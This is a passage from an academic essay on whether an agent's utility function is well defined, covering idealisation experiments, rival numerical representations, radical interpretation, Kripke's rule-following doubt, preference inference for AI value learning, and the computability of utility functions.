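| Transitivity, laboratory | 17 | 5 | 66 | 12 |
| Independence, laboratory | 47 | 16 | 34 | 3 |
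| Independence, online | 40 | 24 | 31 | 5 |
| Opposite of independence, online | 41 | 22 | 31 | 6 |

The laboratory results give idealisation some support. When people resolved a conflict between a rule and their choices, they usually kept the rule and changed their choices, as Savage did. This suggests that many violations, at least of transitivity, are mistakes by people's own standards. People may have left other conflicts unresolved because they were tired, since they did so somewhat more often towards the end of the experiment.

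The support is weaker for independence, which expected utility theory requires. Online participants revised their choices to fit the opposite of independence as often as to fit independence. Those revisions may show only that some people follow whatever rule they have adopted. Among people who scored above average on a test of careful thinking, 27 per cent changed their choices to fit independence and 30 per cent dropped it, compared with 36 and 17 per cent of those who scored below average. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these are only correlations, but they are not what we would expect if clearer thinking led people to independence.

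The experiment also didn't test completeness or continuity, and it offered only one chance to revise a few choices, which is far less than the full reflection idealisers have in mind.

### More than one way to be consistent

Even someone who accepts all the axioms may not have a single idealised self. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants that people ought to have the precise preferences of an expected utility maximiser, but denies that we can therefore measure their welfare as if they already had those preferences. The axioms require consistent preferences but don't determine which ones, and people's existing desires may not determine this either.

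One of her examples is a choice between three flats. Flat C is small and close to nature, with a medium commute. Flat D is medium-sized and far from nature, with a short commute. Flat E is large and a medium distance from nature, with a long commute. Someone who compares two flats at a time and prefers the one that is better on more of these features will choose D over C, E over D, and C over E. They can break the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences, and each reversal puts a different flat at the top. If they have no settled view about how much space is worth an extra half-hour of travel, nothing about them makes any one of the three reversals correct.

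The same is true of Allais's lotteries. Savage kept his preference for the safe prize and changed the other, but doing the reverse would have been just as consistent. With the prizes in the earlier table, and utilities of 0 for nothing and 1 for $2,500, keeping the preference for the safe prize makes the utility of $2,400 greater than 33/34, or about 0.97, while reversing that preference makes it less. Thoma suspects there is often no psychological fact about which change better reflects a person's attitude to risk.

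She notes that economists can avoid the fallacy by allowing welfare rankings to be incomplete, as Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel do. Their basic criterion ranks one option above another only if the person's preference between them doesn't depend on irrelevant circumstances. If Ruth would value a mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling, the mug is better for her than $3 and worse than $8, but the criterion doesn't rank it against $5. Ruth may one day settle on a price between the two, but until she does, there may be no single utility function that her idealised self would have.

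## Whether any facts single out one function as an agent's own

We can't avoid the difficulties of idealisation by looking for a function that Ruth's actual behaviour maximises, because such a function is far too easy to find. If we assign 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, she maximises the result perfectly, whether she spends Saturday at the beach or hopping on one leg.

### A function that fits any behaviour

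Daniel Dewey gave a precise version of this function in a 2011 paper about AI systems that learn what to value. An agent exchanges actions and observations with its surroundings, and a rule A determines each action from everything that has happened so far. Dewey's function assigns 1 to a complete history if every action in it is the one that A yields at that point, and 0 to every other history. An agent therefore maximises the function by following A at every step. Because the construction works for any rule, every agent is what Dewey called an observation-utility maximiser, or O-maximiser, and O-maximisers have no characteristic behaviour in common. An even simpler function gives every history the same number, so anything Ruth does maximises it.

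Dewey's function can't predict anything, because we have to know what Ruth will do before we can write the function down. The museum's 0.7, by contrast, came from one choice and predicts others. Someone could build a machine that actually scores its possible actions with Dewey's function and picks the highest. But to score them it has to work out what A would do, and that already settles which action it takes, so the scoring makes no difference.

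The trick works only if outcomes can include Ruth's own actions and the circumstances in which she chose them. If outcomes are only places, no utility function fits circular preferences, such as preferring the beach to the museum, the museum to home, and home to the beach. But if outcomes can also include what she turned down, "the beach instead of the museum" and "the beach instead of home" are different outcomes. A function can then fit her choices by assigning 1 to the option she picks from each pair and 0 to the one she rejects.

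Deciding how much the outcomes should leave out is hard. A complete description of the world on Saturday evening includes what Ruth did that day, so the trivial function is available again if outcomes are whole worlds. But allowing only places would exclude too much. Sen's polite dinner guest may care about not taking the largest apple, so his outcomes have to mention the other apples. Broome's solution in *Weighing goods* is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Under this rule, good manners can distinguish two outcomes, but the mere fact that the agent happened to do something can't. The rule relies on a judgement about what it makes sense to care about, and we can't get that judgement from behaviour.

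Once we have settled on the outcomes, the claim that Ruth maximises a utility function is informative about her because it could be false. More than one function may still fit her choices.

### Rival numbers for the same preferences

Arrow's squared utilities fit all of Ruth's choices, and so do her utilities cubed (1, 0.343 and 0). To score a lottery with the cubes, we take the cube root of each one, average the roots by probability, and cube the result.

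| Option | Original numbers, averaged | Cubed numbers, with the new rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beach | 1 | 1 |
| Friend's lottery | 0.75 | 0.422 |
| 70 per cent chance of the beach | 0.7 | 0.343 |
| Museum | 0.7 | 0.343 |
| Home | 0 | 0 |

The two columns rank all possible lotteries the same way, because cubing never changes which of two numbers is larger. But the distances between the numbers differ. In the original column, the step from home to the museum is more than twice as large as the step from the museum to the beach, while in the cubed column it is only about half as large. Any other conversion that keeps larger numbers larger would also preserve the ranking.

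Averaging is simpler, which is a good reason to use the original numbers. This simplicity is also a reason to think that Ruth wants the museum with a strength of 0.7 rather than 0.343 only if the two descriptions really disagree about her.

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, raised the same problem for beliefs. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 0.7 probability that Saturday will be dry. A trip to the beach is worth 1 to her if it is dry and 0 if it rains, so she is indifferent between the beach and a museum visit worth 0.7 whatever the weather. Following Zynda's example, we multiply each probability by nine and add one, so dry weather gets 7.3, rain gets 3.7 and certainty gets 10. These numbers break the laws of probability, because the numbers for dry weather and rain add up to 11, although it is certain that one or the other will happen. To compensate,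 we score an act by multiplying each event's number by the utility of the outcome in that event, subtracting that utility once, and adding the results. The beach scores (7.3 × 1 − 1) + (3.7 × 0 − 0) = 6.3, and the museum scores 10 × 0.7 − 0.7 = 6.3. Ruth is still indifferent, because every act's score is nine times its expected utility.

Even if an agent's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, they don't show that her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Zynda concludes that anyone who uses representation theorems to defend probabilism, the view that rational degrees of belief obey those laws, has three options. They can give up realism about degrees of belief, treat them as purely qualitative, or find another reason, such as simplicity, to prefer the usual probabilities.

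One might object that Zynda's numbers are only the usual ones in another notation. The philosopher Alan Hájek replied to this in 2008 that probabilism is by definition about functions that satisfy the standard axioms, which non-additive functions don't. He admitted that this was perhaps "flat-footed", and said that anyone who wanted a more permissive probabilism should state it that way. One could say the same about utility. Ruth's cubed numbers aren't utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because we don't simply average them. But this settles only how to use the word "utility", and if both sets of numbers describe the same state of mind, they aren't different theories of it.

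### When two descriptions say the same thing

Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, argues that Hájek's reply makes sense only if at most one set of numbers can correctly describe a person's beliefs. Elliott thinks that beliefs, which aren't numbers, are probably patterns of connections in the brain, and that one such pattern could have several correct numerical descriptions, only some of which obey the usual axioms.

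The table applies Elliott's examples to Ruth. Every row yields the same preferences.

| Description | Belief in dry weather | What else has to change | Who counts it as equivalent to the first row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.7 | Nothing | Everyone |
| Rescaled | 7 | Nothing | Scalar and structural realists, constructivists |
| Zynda's | 7.3 | The rule subtracts each utility once | Structural realists, constructivists |
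| Multiplicative | 5.01 | The rule multiplies instead of adding | Structural realists, constructivists |
| Risk attitude | 0.8, say | A further function turns 0.8 into 0.7 | Constructivists |
| State-dependent | 0.5, say | Utilities vary with the weather | Constructivists |

Numerical realists accept only the first row. Scalar realists also accept the second, because multiplying all of Ruth's degrees of belief by ten and changing nothing else leaves her preferences the same. Decision theorists already use this argument to treat utilities related by a positive affine transformation as equivalent. Structural realists, including Elliott, accept some changes that preserve the preferences only if we rewrite the rule to match.

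Boards of 2 and 3 metres laid end to end make 5 metres. We could instead record a length of x metres as 10 to the power of x. The boards would then measure 100 and 1,000, and we would multiply these to get their combined length, 100,000. Some formulas would have to change, although the objects they describe would not. By Hooke's law, for example, the force that stretches a spring is proportional to the distance it stretches. An unstretched spring has stretched 0 metres, which is 1 on the new scale, so the old formula would wrongly imply that some force is stretching it.

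*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* turns this idea into a test. Two theories have the same structure if we can convert each quantity in one into its counterpart in the other and get the same preferences. The conversion must be reversible and depend only on the number, so two events that both have 0.7 get the same new number. Realists also think of beliefs and desires as independent causes of preference, so any beliefs the theory permits must be able to combine with any utilities it permits. The conversion must preserve this.

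The multiplicative description passes. It replaces each probability p with 10 to the power p, so dry weather gets about 5.01 and rain about 2.00. To score an act, we raise each event's number to the power of the act's utility in that event, then multiply the results. The beach scores 5.01¹ × 2.00⁰ = 5.01. The museum scores 10 to the power 0.7, which is also 5.01. Taking logarithms recovers the original numbers, and this works for any other beliefs and utilities Ruth might have had.

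The state-dependent description fails. Suppose we describe Ruth as thinking dry and wet weather equally likely. To keep her preferences the same, we multiply her utilities by 1.4 for dry weather and 0.6 for wet. The museum is then worth 0.98 on a dry day and 0.42 on a wet one, which still averages 0.7. But a conversion that depends only on the number can't turn 0.7 into both 0.98 and 0.42. The state-dependent description is a different hypothesis about Ruth, in which she is less confident of dry weather but has more at stake if it comes.

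The risk attitude is a less clear case. Ruth might be 80 per cent confident of dry weather but treat this as 70 per cent when she chooses, which is a different state of mind from being 70 per cent confident. Elliott also considers the idea that the 0.8 and the adjustment together are just a more detailed account of what the standard theory calls 0.7. Even if that is right, the 0.8 alone doesn't describe what the 0.7 described.

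Elliott's draft is mainly about beliefs and keeps utilities fixed in most of its examples, but its test also allows conversions of utility. Ruth's cubed utilities pass the test because we can undo the cubing, the result depends only on the number we cube, the cubed utilities combine with any probabilities, and the new rule gives the same preferences. A structural realist should therefore say that 0.7 and 0.343 describe the same desire.

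The ratio of Ruth's gaps can still be meaningful. Zynda suggested that if rival numbers represent the same beliefs, only the features they share can be real, which seemed to leave only their order. Elliott answers with the example of length. One board really can be as long as two others together, even though the metre scale represents joining boards by addition and the multiplicative scale by multiplication. Similarly, the ratio of 3 to 7 represents a fact about how Ruth trades the museum against chances of the beach, and the cubed numbers represent the same fact through a different rule. If the strength of her desires also affected how fast she walked to the bus stop, we could rewrite the law connecting the two to fit the cubed numbers.

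The conversion can even reverse the order. Elliott's slides include scales on which longer objects get smaller numbers. By the same reasoning, the reversed numbers in the notebook, with the beach at 0 and home at 1, describe Ruth's desires correctly if we add that she chooses the option with the lowest number. The only reason we don't call this her utility function is our convention that larger numbers are better.

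Structural realism thus removes many apparent rivals, but not all. The standard and state-dependent descriptions of Ruth still differ on what she believes and wants, and no choice between acts would show which is true.

### Working out beliefs and desires from preferences

Donald Davidson and David Lewis thought that enough physical facts would settle such questions. They imagined a radical interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person but has to work out what she believes, wants and means. They hoped the interpreter could infer her preferences from her behaviour, then use a representation theorem to derive her beliefs and desires from them.

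In *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that this plan faces a trilemma, because every existing theorem leaves the interpretation open, requires more consistency than people have, or requires information that the interpreter can't get.

Lewis and Davidson both relied on Ethan Bolker's theorem for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which people rank propositions rather than lotteries with stated probabilities. The theorem's assumptions are fairly modest, but these rankings determine only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give the example of Karla, who wants a successful career. Let X be the proposition that it will snow in London and Karla will have a successful career, and let Y be the same proposition with snow in Copenhagen. Two interpretations of Karla could look like this, using invented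 numbers and assigning utility 0 to propositions that are certain to be true.

| | Probability of X | Utility of X | Probability of Y | Utility of Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First interpretation | 0.30 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Second interpretation | 0.48 | 0.625 | 0.49 | 0.816 |

In both rows, the products are 0.3 for X and 0.4 for Y, and Karla prefers Y. But she thinks X more likely on the first interpretation and Y more likely on the second. To get from the first to the second, we multiply each proposition's probability by 1 plus 0.6 times its utility, and divide its utility by the same number. This leaves all her preferences unchanged if nothing she considers has too low a utility (−1.6 would be acceptable).

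Hattiangadi and Stefánsson focus mostly on beliefs, but the example also matters for utility. Y's utility is 1.6 times X's on the first interpretation and only about 1.3 times on the second. Both interpretations put zero in the same place, so no positive affine transformation converts one utility function into the other. Davidson compared the remaining choice between interpretations to the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. That comparison seems too optimistic by Elliott's test, because the new probability depends on both the old probability and how much Karla wants the proposition to be true.

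Ruth's lotteries avoid this problem because their probabilities are given. If she is indifferent when the stated probability is 70 per cent, and she believes that figure, we know which probability to use in calculating her expected utility. But an interpreter can't assume that she believes it, because her beliefs are part of what the interpreter is trying to discover.

Savage's theorem yields a single probability function, but it requires preferences about impossible acts. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that two acts with the same outcome in every state are enough. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think even this is too much. An agent who thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone still needs an act that has the same outcome whether that happens or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. They conclude that having beliefs and desires can't require meeting Savage's conditions, since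 ordinary people have beliefs and desires without meeting them.

James Joyce and Richard Bradley found other ways to get a single function. Joyce adds a separate ranking of propositions by how likely the person thinks they are, which is what the interpreter was trying to find out. Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. Karla might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. Offering her a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer would reveal which dinner she prefers, but not which conditional. Neither Joyce nor Bradley meant the theory for radical interpreters, so this is no objection to their work as decision theory.

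Lewis placed more constraints on interpretation than the theorem does. Under his principle of charity, the interpreter should give Karla the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone with her history. The interpreter would need very strong evidence to conclude that she wanted a saucer of mud for no further reason, to take Elizabeth Anscombe's example. Lewis also held that some properties are more natural than others, as "green" is more natural than "green until Tuesday and blue afterwards", and that interpretations should favour the natural ones. Both ideas count against Dewey's function, because "whatever Ruth does" is not a sensible thing to want and does not naturally group a beach trip with a tax return.

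Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that we can't start from charity, because to say which beliefs are reasonable for Karla, we need to know her evidence and what she believed before she got it. They also find neither of the two probability functions more natural than the other. They mention J. Robert G. Williams's further problem of "bubble" interpretations, on which a person thinks events outside her immediate surroundings very unlikely and doesn't care about them. Williams argues that the facts available to the interpreter don't rule these interpretations out. Charity might, because most people plainly have reason to care about absent friends. But then the facts that pick out Ruth's utility function include facts about what is worth caring about, which we can't get from her behaviour or the mathematics.

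The trilemma is a serious objection to the claim that preferences alone settle what people believe and want. It is less of a problem for realists who expect to learn about desires from the brain as well, because the brains of a state-dependent Ruth and a standard one might well differ. Lewis thought that if the known principles left too much open, we hadn't yet found all of them.

### Kripke's doubt about rules

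Saul Kripke raised a more general doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant "quus", a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should have answered 5. All her past answers fit both functions, so they can't show which one she meant.

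Kripke argues that even if she was always disposed to answer 125, this doesn't settle which function she meant. First, her dispositions cover only finitely many numbers, because some are so long that she would die before reading them, and infinitely many functions agree on all the others. Second, she is disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and we can't call these mistakes unless we already know which function she meant.

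Both objections apply to utility. Ruth has no disposition to choose or refuse a lottery with a million prizes and probabilities written out to a thousand decimal places. One function scores such lotteries by expected utility and another gives them all 0, yet both fit every choice she could make. As for mistakes, if she picks B over A and C over D in Allais's lotteries, we can say either that she has slipped or that she isn't following the expected utility rule. Chappell's question about which computation Bob's brain performs has the same form.

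One can reply that Ruth would extend her preferences in the usual way if she had enough memory and time. Kripke was sceptical, since nobody knows how a person would behave with a vastly enlarged brain, and we can't stipulate that she would go on following her rule without assuming that she has one. Lewis answered that addition is more natural than quaddition. Expected utility is likewise more natural than a rule that changes at a million prizes.

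Jared Warren offered a different reply in 2020. We add long numbers by adding single digits, carrying, and moving to the next column, and we have dispositions to perform each of these steps correctly. Together the steps determine an answer for numbers of any length, even those nobody could live long enough to add. If this works for addition, it could also work for utility, as long as Ruth's brain values outcomes by repeating a few simple steps. It wouldn't help if she goes by feel, because then there are no steps to combine.

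Kripke's solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, was that we count someone as adding when her answers agree with those of her community. This is plausible for arithmetic, where other people can tell Ruth that she forgot to carry. They can't correct her about the museum in the same way, because a utility of 0.7 isn't supposed to be the same for everyone.

### Telling wants from mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann formulated the problem of mistakes mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They were interested in AI systems that would infer what people want from watching them and then help them get it. Such a system has to separate a person's wants from her method of turning them into actions, because the method may be faulty.

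Suppose Joe takes the cream cake whenever it is at the front of the cafeteria counter, and otherwise takes fruit. At least four accounts fit this behavior.

| Account | What Joe wants | How he chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Mainly to eat healthily | Well, but he gives in to food that is close to him |
| Perfectly rational | Whatever he takes | He always does what he most wants |
| Perfectly irrational | To avoid whatever he takes | He always does what he least wants |
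| Indifferent | Nothing | By a fixed routine |

Watching Joe for longer won't help, because all four accounts can imply the same behaviour in every possible situation. Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the wants and the method, and showed that this measure doesn't favour the ordinary account.

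The proof starts from the simplest account that fits Joe. Applying its method to its wants yields his behaviour, so a program for his behaviour needs to be only slightly longer than the program for that account. A few more lines turn the program for his behaviour into any of the last three accounts. For example, "want whatever this program outputs, and always do what you want" gives the perfectly rational one. All three are therefore almost as simple as the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, less formally, that the ordinary account is probably much more complex, because it contains information that Joe's behaviour alone doesn't, about which of his actions are errors.

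The perfectly rational account is the same as Dewey's function. The perfectly irrational account reverses that function, and by Elliott's test the two accounts are the same description in different notations, because wanting and avoiding have swapped places throughout. They differ in practice if someone keeps the function and discards the method of choosing that goes with it. A machine that learned the reversed function and tried to maximise it for Joe would give him what he avoids. The ordinary account differs from both in more than notation, because it allows Joe to act against his wants only some of the time.

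Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that a similar argument seems to prove too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions. We could put the entire history of the universe into the "starting conditions", so that the laws explained nothing, yet nobody concludes from this that simplicity fails to support real laws. Program length may also be the wrong measure of simplicity. These are good reasons not to read the theorem as showing that people have no particular wants. But his reply offers no measure that would select the ordinary account of Joe, and the theorem shows that program length, the most familiar measure, doesn't select it.

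We could also look for the division inside Joe's brain. If one part tracked how healthy each food is and another drew his hand to whatever was closest, we could disable the second and see whether he switched to fruit. This would go beyond the theorem, which concerns only behaviour. We would still have to decide whether the first part contains his wants and the second is a fault, or whether he has two wants, one for health and one for convenience.

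Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need assumptions about what counts as a want or a mistake, and that observation can't supply them. One such assumption is that people's regrets are usually sincere. If Joe says after lunch that he shouldn't have had the cake, we count eating it as a mistake. Without the assumption, his remark is only more behaviour, and it is consistent with Joe being perfectly rational and wanting to eat the cake and then complain about it.

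In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested how well a system could learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. They simulated agents with known faults, such as short-sightedness, and trained neural networks to infer both the agents' methods and their goals. The networks still needed help, such as tasks with known goals or a starting assumption that the agents were close to rational. Learning the method sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the networks' imprecise planning reduced accuracy by more than learning the method improved it.

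In the same year, Armstrong proposed building a utility function for a person from the comparisons they make in their own thinking, as when Joe imagines two lunches and feels that one would be better. Where the comparisons conflict, the procedure would give weight to the person's preferences about their preferences. It would always produce some function, but Armstrong aimed for an adequate one and didn't claim it was the only one that could count as the person's own.

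## Whether the function can be computed

Even if something picks out one function as Ruth's own, it may be impossible to calculate that function's values. A utility function is computable if some algorithm can evaluate it, to any desired accuracy, for every outcome. Many functions exist that are not computable, and no real computer could evaluate many of those that are. For example, the number of steps in an enormous Goodstein sequence is computable in principle, because an algorithm could generate the sequence and count them, but no physical machine could finish the task. The same is true of the output of Christiano's hypothetical deliberation, which he defined by a program.

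A utility function over finitely many outcomes poses little difficulty, because a program can store a table such as "beach 1, museum 0.7, home 0" and look up the answer. This works even if nobody knows which table is right. Suppose the museum's utility is 0.7 if some unsolved conjecture is true and 0.6 if it is false. One of two short tables is then correct, so an algorithm exists, though nobody can say which table it uses. The only exception is a utility that no program can approximate to every accuracy, and even then a table could be right to any chosen number of decimal places.

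With infinitely many outcomes, there are more utility functions than algorithms. Every algorithm is a finite text, so we can arrange them all in an endless list. We can't do this for the functions that give each of the outcomes 1, 2, 3, … a utility of 0 or 1. Any list of such functions leaves out one that differs from the first function on outcome 1, from the second on outcome 2, and so on. Most utility functions therefore have no algorithm that computes them.

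Alan Turing's halting problem of 1936 gives an example of a utility function that no algorithm can compute. Suppose Ruth's outcomes are computer programs, and she prefers every program that stops to every program that runs forever, but is otherwise indifferent. Her ranking is complete and transitive, and a function represents it by assigning 1 to programs that stop and 0 to the rest. If an algorithm could evaluate this function, someone could write a program that computes its own utility, then runs forever if the answer is 1 and stops if the answer is 0. The algorithm would be wrong about that program, so there is no such algorithm.

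Ruth probably couldn't have this ranking. If her brain can compute only what a computer can, she isn't disposed to pick the better program in every case, and a constructivist about utility would have to say that her actual preferences are different. This isn't a problem for someone who takes utility to measure what is better, because which outcomes are better doesn't depend on what anyone's brain can compute.

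### Preferences that an algorithm can confirm

Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, proved that a shopper's strict preference between bundles of goods is computable exactly when a computable utility function represents it. The amounts in each bundle are computable numbers, which a program can approximate as closely as we like. The strict preference is computable if an algorithm, given the programs for any two bundles, eventually confirms that the first is better whenever it is. If the first isn't better, the algorithm may run forever.

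The algorithm has to be one-sided because of ties. Suppose Ruth cares only about how much rice she gets, and compares one kilo with an amount that a program reports more and more accurately. She will eventually see any difference between the amounts, but if they are the same she will never be sure, because the next report might reveal a tiny difference. Indifference is therefore generally not computable, but the usual construction of a utility function, which goes back to Debreu, relies on it.

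Richter and Wong found a way round this.

1. They list the bundles whose amounts are fractions, and select a sequence of them with no ties, such that whenever the shopper prefers x to y, some member of the sequence lies strictly between the two.
2. They match the members with the fractions between 0 and 1 in the same order, so that better bundles get larger fractions.
3. The utility of a bundle x is the greatest lower bound of the fractions that belong to bundles better than x. If nothing is better than x, its utility is 1.
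4. To calculate this number, they run more and more comparisons for longer and longer. Each member that turns out better than x gives an upper limit on its utility, and each that turns out worse gives a lower limit. They stop when the limits are close enough.

The calculation never has to establish that two bundles are equally good.

Computable preferences must also be continuous. The algorithm confirms that x is better than y using only approximate amounts, so it would give the same answer for any bundles close enough to x and y. This rules out Ruth's lexicographic ranking of day trips, in which lunch matters only if the hours of sunshine are exactly equal. If we allow only computable amounts of sunshine, Debreu's argument against a utility function no longer works, because there are no more such amounts than programs, so we can match each amount with a different fraction. The ranking then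 has a utility function, but not a computable one.

A shopper who can compute the utility of every bundle may still be unable to compute which one is best. In 1958 Georg Kreisel gave examples of computable functions with no computable maximum point. Richter and Wong showed that this can't happen to their shopper if she never ranks a blend of two bundles below both of them. They also showed that if a finite record of purchases satisfies Houthakker's condition and the shopper always spends her whole budget, some computable utility function fits the record. An infinite record that meets the same conditions may fit no computable utility function, even when an algorithm can work out every purchase.

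Richter and Wong's theorem is consistent with two results that sound less favourable. *Uncomputability and undecidability in economic theory* (Velupillai, 2009) states that maximising choice is undecidable because preference orderings are. *Recursive Rational Choice* (Lewis, 1981) proves that no algorithm solves the general problem of rational choice over a continuum of options, and concludes that describing choices in the language of algorithms is different from having an algorithm that makes them. A question is undecidable if no algorithm always answers it yes or no, whereas Richter and Wong's shopper only needs an algorithm that confirms strict preferences. For example, "more rice is better" is undecidable in this sense, but its utility function is the amount of rice.

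In *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem*, Bridges and Richman (1991) found that Debreu's existence theorem fails in recursive mathematics, where functions have to be computable. Their example can't meet all of Richter and Wong's conditions, since those guarantee a computable function. Debreu asks only that a ranking be continuous, while Richter and Wong ask for an algorithm that confirms strict preferences, and for options that are bundles of computable amounts. The difference matters even for simple tastes. Suppose a loaf of bread is always worth c kilos of rice to Ruth, where c is a number that no program can approximate to arbitrary accuracy. Her ranking is continuous, and "kilos of rice plus c times the loaves" represents it. But she has no computable utility function, because if she had one, we could use it to calculate c by comparing one loaf with different amounts of rice.

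### Calculating utilities from lotteries

The usual proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives no method for finding the museum's matching probability. Li's Lean version assumes that we can decide whether two real numbers are equal, which no algorithm can do in general. Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (2025) fills this gap by adding one condition to the axioms. Preferences must be continuous, and for every simple lottery (one with finitely many prizes and fractional probabilities) there must be an algorithm that lists everything strictly better and another that lists everything strictly worse. Then a computable utility function exists, and we can calculate it from the preferences.

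For Ruth's three days, we can avoid having to ask whether she is exactly indifferent by asking two questions at once. Does she strictly prefer the museum to a one-third chance of the beach, with home otherwise? And does she strictly prefer a two-thirds chance of the beach, with home otherwise, to the museum? At least one answer must be yes, because the museum's utility can't be both at most one third and at least two thirds. We wait for the first yes, discard the third of the scale that it rules out, and repeat with what is left. After twenty rounds, the remaining range is about 0.0003 wide and still contains the museum's utility, 0.7.

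Lopez-Wild's theorem also covers infinitely many outcomes, such as all possible sums of money, and lotteries that spread probability over a range of them. Economists usually need this case, and nobody can write out a table for it. He proved the converse only for sets of outcomes that are compact in a computable sense, and left open whether a similar result holds for Savage's theorem. In a companion paper, *Computable Qualitative Probability*, he gives an algorithm that recovers probabilities from judgements about which of two events is more likely.

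These algorithms rely on the person giving reliable answers. If someone has Tversky's circular preferences, or gives one answer when choosing and another when naming a price, the resulting number will depend on the order of the questions. The theorem removes a mathematical obstacle to calculating Ruth's utilities, but an economist would still need her to answer consistently.

### The theorem in constructive mathematics

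Some mathematicians accept that an object exists only if they can construct it. Their approach, called constructive mathematics, is unrelated to constructivism about utility. It does not assume the law of the excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false, because we may have no way to establish which.

The standard proof of the expected utility theorem uses that law near the beginning, when it assumes that Ruth either is or isn't indifferent between the best outcome and the worst. *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (Prasad, 2023) shows that the theorem fails without the law.

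His counterexample has three stages of knowledge. At the first, a mathematical conjecture is unresolved. That stage may lead to one where someone has proved the conjecture or to one where someone has refuted it. Suppose Ruth will prefer the beach to the museum if the conjecture is proved, and the museum if it is refuted. For now she prefers neither, but she isn't indifferent, because in this framework she can assert indifference only if no later discovery could give her a preference.

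Her preferences satisfy Prasad's versions of the weak order, independence and continuity axioms. At the first stage they do so trivially, since the axioms are conditions on strict preferences and she has none. A utility function for all three stages would have to be continuous, which here means that a number assigned at the first stage must stay the same at the later ones. No such function exists, because the beach's number would have to be larger than the museum's after a proof and smaller after a refutation.

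Prasad restores the theorem with an assumption he calls minimal comparability. At every stage, it must be possible to confirm either that Ruth is indifferent among all lotteries or that she strictly prefers some lottery to another. Her other comparisons can remain undecided. A strict preference provides two fixed points for the scale, and complete indifference means that no scale is needed. The standard proof relies on the law of excluded middle to establish that one of these cases holds. The resulting functions may apply only to neighbouring stages, but a slightly stronger assumption combines them into a single function.

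Minimal comparability is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose Ruth prefers the beach if it is warmer than 20 degrees and the museum if it is colder, and thermometers can only narrow the temperature down to a range. At exactly 20 degrees, no reading can confirm a preference or indifference, so minimal comparability fails. Yet we can represent her preferences by giving the museum 0 and the beach the temperature minus 20. We could also square the beach's number and keep its sign. Both functions give the same ranking in every choice, but to turn the first into the second we must multiply by the distance from 20 degrees, which is zero at 20 degrees and so isn't a positive multiplier. In this setting, a utility function can exist without being unique up to positive affine transformation.

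The other remedy is to restore the law of excluded middle. Prasad proves that the axioms are then both necessary and sufficient, as in the classical theorem, but the proof is no longer constructive. So the classical result isn't wrong, but it establishes that a function exists in a sense that someone who demands a construction needn't accept.

### A button that may never be pressed

It seems natural to think that any function in Ruth's brain must be computable. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, examined this assumption in his blog post *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He describes a view he calls reductive utility, on which a rational agent's preferences come from a computable function that takes in a complete physical description of the world and outputs the world's value.

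In his example, you get 10 units of utility if you ever press a button and −10 if you never do. We can describe a possible world as an endless string of digits, one for each day, with a 1 on the day you press the button and a 0 on every other day. The utility function takes one line to state, but it isn't computable.

To see why, suppose an algorithm could calculate the utility of every string to within 1 unit. Given the string of all zeros, it would have to output something near −10 and stop after reading finitely many digits, say the first thousand. Given the string whose only 1 is on day 1,001, it would read the same thousand digits and again output something near −10, although the correct answer is 10.

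The argument applies to any function of endless strings. A computable function has to be continuous, meaning that for any margin of error, digits far enough along the string can't change the value by more than that margin. Suppose pressing the button were worth 10 × 0.9ⁿ on day n, and never pressing it were worth 0. After a hundred days without a press, an algorithm could stop and return 0 with an error of less than 0.0003. The original function has no such stopping point, even on a faster computer, because the decisive digit may always lie further on.

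Wanting something to happen eventually, as in the button example, isn't obviously irrational. If we allow such preferences, we have to give up either the demand for computability or the idea that utility is a function of whole worlds. A defender of reductive utility may be glad to exclude them instead. Waiting until tomorrow seems harmless every day, but someone who always waits ends up with −10, so perhaps no sensible agent has such preferences.

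### Valuing propositions instead of worlds

Demski prefers to give up the second. He uses Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, which assigns values directly to propositions. The value of a proposition must equal the average value of the cases it covers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Ruth values the beach at 1 and the museum at 0.7. If she thinks that going out on Saturday means the beach with probability 0.6 and the museum with probability 0.4, going out must be worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 to her. We could divide "Ruth goes to the beach" into further cases, according to the weather or what she has for lunch, and divide those again. The axioms let this go on forever, so there need not be a complete description of a world for a utility function to evaluate.

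An agent of this kind can handle the button. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.2 that nobody will ever press the button, 0.4 that someone will press it on the first day, 0.2 on the second, 0.1 on the third, and half the previous day's probability on each day after that.

| Days without a press | Probability of an eventual press | Value of the situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8 | 6 |
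| 1 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −3.3 |

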